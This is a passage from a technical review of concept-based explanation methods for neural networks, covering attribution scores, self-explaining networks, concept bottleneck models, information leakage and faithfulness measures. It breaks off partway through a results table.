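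Even a slope measured without noise can be misleading. Suppose a logit rises by 4 as the score for "stripes" goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. For a zebra with a score of 2, the slope is zero, so the score times the slope is also zero, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit by 4.

Integrated gradients, first developed for saliency maps, deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of no stripes, the slope is 4 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is therefore 2, and multiplying it by the stripes score of 2 gives the missing 4.

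Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply the idea to TCAV's concept directions. With v a direction of length one, $a$ the picture's activations and $a'$ the baseline's, their score is

$$\bigl((a - a') \cdot v\bigr) \int_0^1 \nabla h\bigl(a' + \alpha(a - a')\bigr) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

The first factor measures how far the picture lies from the baseline along the concept direction, and the integral is the average slope in that direction. The baseline can be the activations of a black or white image, or of an input that leaves the model undecided. It can also be the picture's own activations with some of the concept subtracted. The formula then reduces to $h(a) - h(a')$, the drop in the output caused by the subtraction.

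They tested the new score on pictures of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical. A network trained to recognise only the orientation classified every test picture correctly, yet TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers. This happened because the network encoded colour, and the slopes in that direction were small but consistent in sign. TCAV's class score counts only the signs of the slopes, regardless of their size. The new score was near zero for colour and about plus or minus 50 percentage points for orientation.

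For real photographs the right answer isn't known, but the results look sensible. For "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey the same maximum score of 1, and gave the players' perceived gender and race 0.85 and 0.91. With integrated gradients, the ball ranked first and the hoop second, while gender and race were indistinguishable from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the network is unbiased.

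Schrouff and colleagues give each concept a local, signed score, but they acknowledge that the scores need not add up to the change in the output. For the last layer of a two-class model, with a baseline where the model predicts 0.5, their formula becomes $\cos^2\theta \times (p - 0.5)$, where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the concept direction and the class's weights. If p is 0.9 and θ is 60 degrees, the concept gets 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. A second concept in almost the same direction, such as "zebra" if the first is "striped", also gets close to 0.1, largely for the same evidence. ICE avoids this double counting by solving for all of a picture's concept scores together.

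### Variance and Shapley values

CRAFT does without gradients. It multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network on them. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index of each concept:

$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } m_j)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Y is the output and $m_j$ is the multiplier of concept j. The numerator is the average variance that would remain in Y if every other concept were held fixed. The index therefore includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others, which a slope at one point can miss.

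If the output is a plain sum, each concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For the first chain-saw photograph, that gives 0.91 for the blade, 0.06 for the engine and 0.03 for vegetation. Squaring removes the sign, so vegetation looks like a weak reason for "chain saw" when it is a reason against it. The indices are shares of variance, so they can't be added up to reconstruct the logit.

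Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. They removed concepts in order of importance, and the logit fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index. Bhusal and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using Sobol indices in FACE. However, TCAV scores are a weak baseline because they don't reflect magnitude.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to concepts, they add the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each concept with its average gain:

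$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|A|!\,(m - |A| - 1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(\eta(A \cup \{j\}) - \eta(A)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over all subsets A of the m concepts that leave out concept j, and η is the quantity being divided. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) use ConceptSHAP to divide a measure they call completeness. They train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, pass these to the rest of the model, and measure how accurate its answers are. If the full model is right 90% of the time, guessing 10%, and the model using only the concept scores 70%, the concepts' completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75.

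Yeh and colleagues give an example that shows why they consider sets of concepts. A model answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half of the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the answer, so those concepts have a completeness of 0, while the full set has a completeness of 1. Shapley values divide this 1 equally among the concepts. Yeh and colleagues argue that a score based on slopes might miss such concepts altogether.

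ConceptSHAP divides accuracy over a dataset, or over one class in a second version, rather than the logit of a single photograph. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticises both ACE and ConceptSHAP for this, because class-level scores neglect the structure of the individual picture. The same formula can divide a single logit if η(A) is the logit that the network computes from the concepts in A alone. But the number of subsets to evaluate grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten concepts to more than 33 million for 25, so programs generally approximate the values by sampling.

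### Where the methods agree

Three small cases, all with "no concept" as the baseline, show how the methods differ. The first is vegetation in the chain-saw photograph, where the logit is linear. The second is the zebra whose logit has levelled off. In the third, the logit is 6 × stripes × grassland and both scores are 1, so the logit is 6 but would be zero if either concept were absent.

| Method | Linear | Levelled off | Product of two concepts |
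|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −1.0 | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Slope × score | −0.5 | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Removing the concept | −0.5 | 4 | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.5 | 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Shapley value of the logit | −0.5 | 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.57 and 0.57 |

In the product case, removing either concept lowers the logit from 6 to 0, so the two effects add up to 12. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always divide the exact total, but they can divide it differently. If the logit were stripes squared times grassland, with both scores at 1, integrated gradients would give stripes two thirds of the total and Shapley values would give it half.

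Fel, Boutin and colleagues worked out the linear case for most of the methods in use. Slope × score, removal and integrated gradients all give each concept's contribution. (Their appendix gives half the contribution for integrated gradients, apparently because of an algebra mistake, but this doesn't change the ranking.) RISE, which averages the output over random selections of concepts, gives half the contribution plus a constant. VarGrad, which measures how much the slope varies under small disturbances, gives every concept zero because the slope of a linear function doesn't vary.

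They then proved that slope × score, removal, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal at the last layer on three common tests. The first test removes concepts from most to least important and measures how quickly the logit falls. The second adds them back. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with each group's total importance. All four methods reach a correlation of 1 on the third test.

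The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because removing a concept from a linear sum lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so a method that reports contributions can hardly fail. The tests also start from the rebuilt activations, which leave out the residual, so a method can score perfectly even if the concepts cover very little of the model. Still, the practical advice is useful. The choice among these four methods doesn't affect the ranking at the last layer, but it does at earlier layers. In ResNet50, the earlier the layer, the less faithful the eight tested methods were on average.

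### Fitting the weights from outside

All of these methods need access to the network's activations. If a model has no activations, or they aren't accessible, one can still fit a surrogate as LIME does, using concepts instead of words or image patches.

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) does this for patient records. Its method, CLEF, explains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest sorted patients into high and low risk of death, using data on 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill test at hospitals around Detroit. CLEF condenses the records' 43 attributes, such as resting blood pressure and medication, into five concepts: fitness, hypertension, obesity/diabetes, dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) and cardiometabolic disease.

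A clinician first names one feature for each concept. The algorithm then proposes more, up to seven per concept, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one. It favours features that would make the surrogate more faithful and that resemble features the clinician has already accepted. For example, a clinician would probably reject "insulin" under "hypertension", even though it might help predict deaths there, and accept it under "diabetes". A patient has a concept if at least one of its features is present.

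To explain the prediction for one patient, CLEF draws 1,000 other real patients from the training data, whereas LIME uses altered inputs. CLEF gives the most similar patients the most weight, then fits either a small decision tree or a logistic regression that predicts the forest's answer from the five concepts. Only the regression is a local linear explanation. CLEF fits a separate regression for each patient, so the weights themselves can differ between patients. CLEF also looks for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. In one example, the prediction for a patient with hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia would have changed from high risk to low risk without the dyslipidemia.

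The regression matched the forest's answers 87% of the time, and the tree matched them 88% of the time. A rival method that learned its concepts from labelled patients reached 77%, and a logistic regression on the raw features reached 67%. That last figure is surprising because the five yes-or-no concepts contain less information than the features they summarise. It may be due more to how that regression was set up than to any advantage of using concepts.

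The experiments simulated the clinician's feedback by accepting any proposal on a list of correct features that Al-Mallah had compiled in advance. The concepts overlap heavily. A body mass index above 30 switches on obesity/diabetes, dyslipidemia and cardiometabolic disease together, so the regression has little basis for dividing the weight among them. Elshawi and Al-Mallah also ran a small test with people, using data altered to make diabetes look protective. All of the participants noticed the bias from the concepts, and 80% noticed it from the raw features. But their charts showed many patients together, so the test concerned the concepts more than the local explanations.

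In *CAVLI*, Shukla, Bharati and Turk combine LIME with TCAV in another way. They fit two LIME surrogates to the same superpixels, one for the model's output and one for its sensitivity to a concept. If the same patches matter in both, they infer that the decision depends on the concept. The concept's score is the correlation between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the sensitivity. The score is local, but scores for different concepts, such as grassland and stripes, don't add up to a logit. The score also relies on location, so a concept can score well just because it appears in the same patches as the real evidence. For zebras, grassland scored higher than stripes in two of three networks, although TCAV ranked stripes first in all three.

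### Why one class beat another

The network picks the class with the highest logit, so a high logit for "beagle" doesn't by itself explain the answer "beagle". A photograph of a beagle probably has a high logit for "English foxhound" too, because much of what supports one class also supports the other.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore explain the margin, the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of an alternative. They find ten concepts for the chosen class with NMF at the last layer and apply integrated gradients to the margin, starting from a baseline with no concepts. Because this layer is linear, the result comes down to a subtraction:

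$$\text{contribution of concept } j = s_j\; p_j\,(W_{\text{beagle}} - W_{\text{foxhound}})$$

Suppose a brown-and-white coat contributes 3.0 to "beagle" and 3.4 to "foxhound". The coat is a strong reason to answer "beagle" rather than "teapot", but it is a reason against answering "beagle" rather than "foxhound", because the difference in its contributions is 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4.

This happened with the real network, a ResNet50. One of the ten beagle concepts counted strongly in favour of the foxhound, while another, important for beagles in general, hardly affected the choice between the two breeds. Several concepts raised both logits by similar amounts, so their effects largely cancelled out. When the beagle was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network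 may confuse beagles with foxhounds partly because few concepts distinguish the two.

They also checked the rankings by removing the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. It also generally had a larger effect than removing the top concepts from the ordinary class-wise ranking, most clearly for concepts that favoured the alternative.

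They advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because NMF loses part of the activations. This loss matters more for the margin between two classes than for a single logit. A residual of 0.3 is small beside a logit of 3.8, but it could change which of two classes ranks higher if their logits are only 0.2 apart. The concepts also come only from pictures of the chosen class. If the network recognises foxhounds by something that beagles lack, the beagle concepts may not include it, and that evidence ends up in the residual. As a next step, Visser and colleagues propose a shared set of concepts for all classes, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder.

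## Can the explanation be built into the model?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed the self-explaining network SENN so that its output for each class is itself a weighted sum of concept scores:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The concept encoder h turns the input into k concept scores. A separate network, θ, takes the same input and produces a weight for each concept. The model computes its output only by summing the weighted scores, so the sum leaves no residual.

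The formula is linear regression, except that the coefficients depend on the input. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) compare SENN to varying-coefficient models, an older family of regressions in which the coefficients change smoothly with other variables.

### Why the formula is not enough

The formula doesn't limit how θ sets the weights. Suppose an ordinary network gives a photograph a "zebra" logit of 6, and the concept encoder gives it a score of 2 for stripes and 1 for grassland. Weights of 3 and 0 reproduce the logit and credit all of it to stripes, but weights of 0 and 6 also reproduce it and credit all of it to grassland. If θ is an arbitrary network, it can produce either split, and a different one for the next photograph. The weighted sum would equal the logit every time without explaining it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also say that, without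 further constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

They therefore require θ to behave like the coefficients of a linear model near each input. If the score for stripes rises slightly, the logit should rise by that amount times the weight. In other words, θ(x) should be the derivative of the output with respect to the concept scores. This is hard to enforce directly, but if it held, the chain rule would give $\nabla f(x) = \theta(x)^T J_h(x)$, where $J_h$ is the table of derivatives of every concept score with respect to every pixel. A program can compute both sides, so training penalises the gap between them:

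$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x)^T J_h(x) \rVert$$

The product rule makes it clearer what this does. The gradient of f has a part that comes from changes in the scores and a part that comes from changes in the weights:

$$\nabla f = \sum_i \theta_i \nabla h_i + \sum_i h_i \nabla \theta_i$$

The first part is $\theta^T J_h$, so the penalty is the length of the second part. The penalty is small when the weights of the active concepts hardly change between similar inputs.

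For example, suppose a model has a single input x, a single concept whose score is also x, and a logit of x². The weight θ(x) = x gives the right logit. At x = 3 the weight is 3, but the logit rises at a rate of 6 per unit of the concept, so the penalty is 3.

Pushing the penalty all the way to zero limits what the model can express. With one concept, a penalty of zero everywhere would force the weight to be constant, and the model would become an ordinary linear function of its concept score. The penalty also doesn't stop the model from shifting weight between two concepts that always have the same score, because the two changes cancel in the second sum. So SENN also needs concepts that don't duplicate each other.

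### Learning the concepts and the weights together

SENN has no concept labels, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add further terms to the training objective. A decoder tries to rebuild the input from the concept scores, which makes h the first half of an autoencoder and discourages it from discarding information. A sparsity term pushes the model to describe each input with few concepts. The full objective is

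$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi \mathcal{L}_h$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$ covers the concepts, and λ and ξ set the strength of the penalties. After training, a handful of examples with the highest scores stand for each concept, much as in ICE.

The penalty lowers accuracy only slightly, at least on easy data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the model was right 99.11% of the time without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size. They left larger images to future work.

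A less obvious drawback is that most of the model's capacity is in θ. For CIFAR-10, the concept encoder had two convolutional layers and θ had five. An explanation gives each concept's weight for a picture but not the reason for that weight, because θ is as opaque as any other network. Later designs restrict the weights in other ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several, such as requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one, or capping their total size. *Q-SENN* (2023) returns to constant weights, keeps only a few of them, and limits them to a small set of values.

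### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also wanted similar inputs to get similar explanations. Their measure looks for the worst case among the inputs x′ close to x:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert}$$

If the concept scores of two photographs differ by 0.1 and their weights differ by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A lower ratio is better. For methods without concepts, the denominator is the distance between the inputs.

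In one illustration, adding faint noise to a digit changed the classifier's probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from post-hoc methods. On the stability measure, SENN was consistently much more stable than the methods it was compared with, including LIME and SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could search for SENN's worst case with gradients but could make only 40 tries per input for LIME, so they probably missed some of LIME's worst cases and made it look more stable than it is. But they also gave LIME and SHAP just 100 samples per explanation, so some of the instability they found in those methods may be sampling noise. SENN's training also penalises almost exactly what the stability test measures, so a good score mainly shows that the training worked.

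They judged intelligibility from examples and ran no user study. For two digits, the explanation gave a large positive contribution to a concept whose top examples were mostly sevens, and they took the concept to mean diagonal strokes. When the CIFAR-10 model mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". Both readings are plausible, but nobody checked whether other people would reach them. *C-SENN* (Sawada, 2022) reports that SENN's concepts become harder to interpret in complex images such as driving scenes, and changes the training to improve them.

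### Bottlenecks with labelled concepts

With a concept bottleneck model, nobody has to guess what the concepts mean, because people choose them and label them in the training data. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

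For the birds, a single linear layer predicts the species from the concepts, so each species' logit is a weighted sum of attribute scores. Unlike SENN's weights, these are the same for every photograph. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead, so a bottleneck model doesn't always provide a local linear explanation.

The models were trained in three ways. In independent training, the final step learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder is trained first, and the final step learns from the concept scores it predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the encoder's concepts can change to suit the task.

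| Model | Error on bird species | Error on knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also tested whether clinicians' concepts could be recovered from a SENN trained on the x-rays. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. At least here, SENN's training did not lead it to learn the concepts that experts use.

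A bottleneck also allows corrections. If the model wrongly detects a bone spur, a radiologist can change that score and the model recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this using the true labels, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped less when the researchers replaced the three-layer network with a linear layer, which makes the grade a weighted sum of the concept scores. The two versions had been about equally accurate before corrections, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The section on preferences and decisions covers people who work alongside bottleneck models.

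### What a concept score contains

The main objection to all these models is that the explanation covers only how the concept scores are summed, not how the encoder produced them. For the birds, the encoder is an Inception network, and the explanation doesn't show how it classified a wing as black. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether a concept score depends only on the relevant part of the input, for example whether the background affects the score for "red fruit". Concept models often failed these tests. The labels may encourage this. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, which trains an encoder to predict a black wing even when the wing is out of sight. An encoder could do that by recognising the species first and then filling in the attributes, the reverse of the order the explanation implies.

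*FaCT* (2025) offers a partial answer. It builds the network from layers called B-cos transforms, whose combined effect on any one image is a linear function of the pixels. Each logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept score is a sum over pixels, so a reader can see which parts of the image a score came from. But the coefficients on the pixels change from image to image, as SENN's do, and knowing which pixels contributed to a score doesn't explain why they did.

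The other half of the objection concerns information leakage, in which a concept score carries information unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a bottleneck that had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. A classifier that used them should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

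This happened because the classifier received probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The encoder might give a nine a probability of 0.1 of being a four, and a zero a probability of 0.001. Neither digit is a four, but the difference between the probabilities helps the classifier separate odd from even. The encoder had learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so joint training was not the cause. In a linear explanation of such a model, "is a 4" could have a large weight, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model relied on whether the digit was a four.

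*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. With c for the yes-or-no concepts, $\hat c$ for the probabilities and y for the label, the leakage is

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

H measures uncertainty about the label, so the leakage is how much the probabilities reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the yes-or-no answers.

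Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious remedies were incomplete. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. It still predicted the label almost perfectly, because the two units also carried information about the missing concept. Adding a free third unit for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the other two. Forcing the concept scores to be uncorrelated didn't remove the leakage either. Passing on only yes-or-no answers helps, but with enough concepts even these can reveal much about the rest of the input.

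*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't hurt accuracy. A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored close to zero only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes reducing leakage by training the model so that each internal representation is predictable from its concept alone.

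### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Labelled concepts rarely cover everything a task requires, and a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, a bottleneck that blocked leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a version with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%.

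An extra training term kept the larger model responsive to corrections by penalising the errors it made when all the concepts were set to their true values. To see whether the larger model used the concepts in the same way as the smaller one, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the smaller model. Without the extra term, 2.0 matched.

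This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their roles, but it doesn't show that they account for most of a prediction. Five hundred small weights can add up to a lot, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests they did. In a local linear explanation, the contribution of the unlabelled units is a residual. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with incomplete concepts a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems fair as long as the explanation shows how large the residual is. Leakage inside a named concept is worse, because the reader can't subtract it.

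Later work has challenged the claim about corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage would be harmless if the unlabelled part holds whatever the concepts lack, and if information about a concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does.

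They also tested correcting concepts one at a time, as a real user would. For bird models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term, 91.2% of the correction sequences at some point raised the average loss above its level with no corrections. A further training term, which penalises any single correction that makes things worse, cut this to 51.4%. But the harm was usually tiny, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

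### Concepts that a language model can describe

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, return to SENN's aim of learning concepts without labels, this time for text. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, has 20 concepts that compete for each word of a document. A concept's score is its total attention over all the words, and the output is a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are the same for every document, as in a bottleneck model.

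Training includes a new test of whether the concepts can be described. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the ten texts in which a concept is most active and summarises what they share in at most ten words, or reports no relation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses only the summary to mark matching words in other texts. If the marked words differ from the words the concept attends to, training penalises the classifier, more heavily for concepts that matter more to its predictions. Training pushes concepts without a describable meaning towards zero. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

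ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat RoBERTa, the ordinary language network it builds on, on all seven datasets. But GPT-4o found a clear meaning in only 60% to 85% of the learned concepts, depending on the dataset. ECO-Concept still takes its word representations from RoBERTa, so the objection about opaque encoders applies here too.

Unlike Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Sun and colleagues tested their explanations on people. First, 42 participants saw sets of four highlighted texts and had to pick the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. They were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% by guessing. ECO-Concept scored highest on every dataset, ahead of two other concept methods and Cockatiel, which applies NMF to a finished text classifier.

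Another 24 participants then tried to predict the model's output, first without an explanation and then with one. They saw 20 beer reviews, which the model had rated as positive or negative, and 20 news articles, which it had sorted into four topics.

| Explanation | Correct on beer reviews | Correct on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
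| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Participants did much better with ECO-Concept than with no explanation, but only slightly better than with Cockatiel. Three people answered each question, giving 60 answers per method and dataset, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel was one answer on beer and two on news. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations improve people's understanding of the model, but the task may have been too easy to support that. The explanation listed how much each concept contributed to the competing classes, so participants could often have found the answer by checking which class had the larger total, without learning anything they could apply to a new text. No participants saw highlighted words without concepts, the text equivalent of a saliency map, so we also can't tell the benefit of concepts from the benefit of highlighting.

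## How faithful is the weighted sum to the model?

ICE's sum equals the network's logit exactly when the residual is included. But the reader sees only the named concepts, so faithfulness concerns how close the sum without the residual is to the logit. For the first chain-saw photograph, the three contributions and the constant add up to 3.5, while the network's logit is 3.8.

Kumar and Ahuja define it by comparing the model with a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the explanation alone:

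$$\text{error} = \int d\bigl(f(x),\, s(E(x))\bigr)\, dx$$

Here f is the model, E(x) is the explanation of input x, s is the surrogate and d measures the distance between the two outputs. In practice, researchers average over a set of test pictures instead of integrating. The definition doesn't specify how the surrogate should combine the concepts, which outputs to compare or which pictures to use, and these choices matter a great deal.

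### Rebuilding the activations

Zhang and colleagues tested ICE by rebuilding the activations from the concept scores and running the rest of the network on them. They compared the result with the network's normal output in two ways. One was the share of pictures that kept the same label. The other was the relative error of a logit, where y is the real logit and ŷ the one from the rebuilt activations:

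$$\frac{\sum_x |y(x) - \hat y(x)|}{\sum_x |y(x)|}$$

If two pictures have logits of 10 and 6, and the rebuilt activations give 9 and 6.6, the relative error is 1.6 / 16 = 10%.

The tests used two ResNet50 networks, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA was the most faithful on both measures. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was the worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying pictures from the activations rebuilt by PCA or NMF lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

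PCA's lead is expected, because provably no other method with the same number of directions can rebuild the activations with a smaller squared error. But PCA can rebuild unrealistic activations, as in the example of eyes and mouths. Fel and colleagues measured how far rebuilt ResNet50 activations lay from the closest real ones, and found a distance of 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means.

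Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding the network's final layers and using the surrogate as the classifier. The explanation would then be 100% faithful, because it would describe the classifier itself, but accuracy would fall by 2 to 5%.

The test was lenient in some respects. The label comparison included only the top five classes, so a surrogate was not penalized for giving a zebra picture a high logit for one of the other 995. The relative error was measured only for the correct class. The test also didn't check the concept weights, so it would not detect a program that displayed the wrong ones. This doesn't affect ICE's own explanations at the last layer, because the weights there follow from the directions.

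### Deleting concepts

The deletion and insertion tests mentioned earlier are more common and need no surrogate. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the top-ranked concepts, and a steep fall in the model's accuracy or logit supports the ranking. In an insertion test, the experimenter adds those concepts to a blank input, and a steep rise supports the ranking.

Grobrügge and colleagues used both tests to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on 500 ImageNet pictures from ten classes. They hid or revealed the segments of a picture in order of importance and plotted the network's accuracy against the share of hidden pixels. HU-MCD did best on both tests, although its lead over MCD was smaller on insertion, where ACE was close to random. The researchers left out segments that matched the residual subspace better than any concept, so the results give little information about what the concepts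 miss.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable for two reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. ACE's test paints over the concept's pixels in grey, MCD's fills them in from the surroundings, and CRAFT's sets the concept score to zero. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove the whole concept and nothing else.

Setting a concept's score to zero can fail to remove the concept from the activations. Suppose the direction for "stripes" is (1, 0) and the direction for "mane" is (0.8, 0.6), because manes in the training pictures usually came with stripes. A picture with a score of 1 on both has activations (1.8, 0.6). Setting the stripes score to zero leaves (0.8, 0.6), so the channel that responds to stripes only drops from 1.8 to 0.8.

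The second fault is that deletion produces unrealistic inputs. A network learns from real photographs, and its behaviour on a zebra photograph with grey patches may reveal little about how it classifies the intact one. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work that altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed its dependence on undesirable features. The same worry applies to activations that no real picture would produce. The worry is weaker at the last layer, but there, as already noted, a method that reports contributions can hardly fail the test.

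Deletion tests also depend only on the order of the concepts. Doubling every weight would make the sum wrong but leave the deletion curve unchanged. These tests therefore can't establish that a weighted sum reproduces a logit.

Deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. Suppose a network outputs "zebra" if it detects either stripes or a mane, and the explanation includes only stripes. Inserting stripes into a blank picture produces that output, but deleting them from a picture that also has a mane changes nothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that two standard criteria of this kind can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third criterion, which checks whether the importance scores predict changes in the output, can disagree with both. Their examples concern words and input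 features, but concept deletion and insertion work the same way.

### Adding up the weighted scores

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which takes the weighted sum at face value. For each class i, the surrogate multiplies the concept scores by the concept weights and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $s_{i,k}(x)$ is the score of the k-th concept for class i, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its weight. The surrogate has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja reason that a surrogate stands for the calculation a reader would do in their head to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should therefore be simple, use everything the explanation shows, and reproduce the outputs for all classes.

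They criticise ICE's test for failing on all three counts. The criticism about the weights is sound, but the one about simplicity seems overstated, since rebuilding the activations and applying the last layer reduces to the same short sum. The simplicity criticism applies better to ConceptSHAP, whose surrogate is a trained network with about a million parameters.

SURF measures two errors, where C is the number of classes, p holds the network's probabilities and $\hat p$ the surrogate's:

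$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

The probability error and the logit error are both averages over the test pictures. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs match, so it runs from 0 to 1. The logit error has no upper limit, and its size depends on the network.

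Each error can miss something the other detects. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probability error is zero while the logit error is 5. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, large mistakes in the logits of unlikely classes also barely change the probabilities. But the logit error gives the predicted class no more importance than any other.

No one knows how faithful an ordinary explanation truly is, so Kumar and Ahuja checked the faithfulness measures on artificial ones. They took a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 classes, and built a perfectly faithful explanation from its last layer. Each class got one concept. The concept's direction was that of the class's weight vector, and its concept weight was the vector's length. They then replaced the concept weights with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally made the directions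 random too.

| Explanation | Measure | Same label | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ICE's test | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
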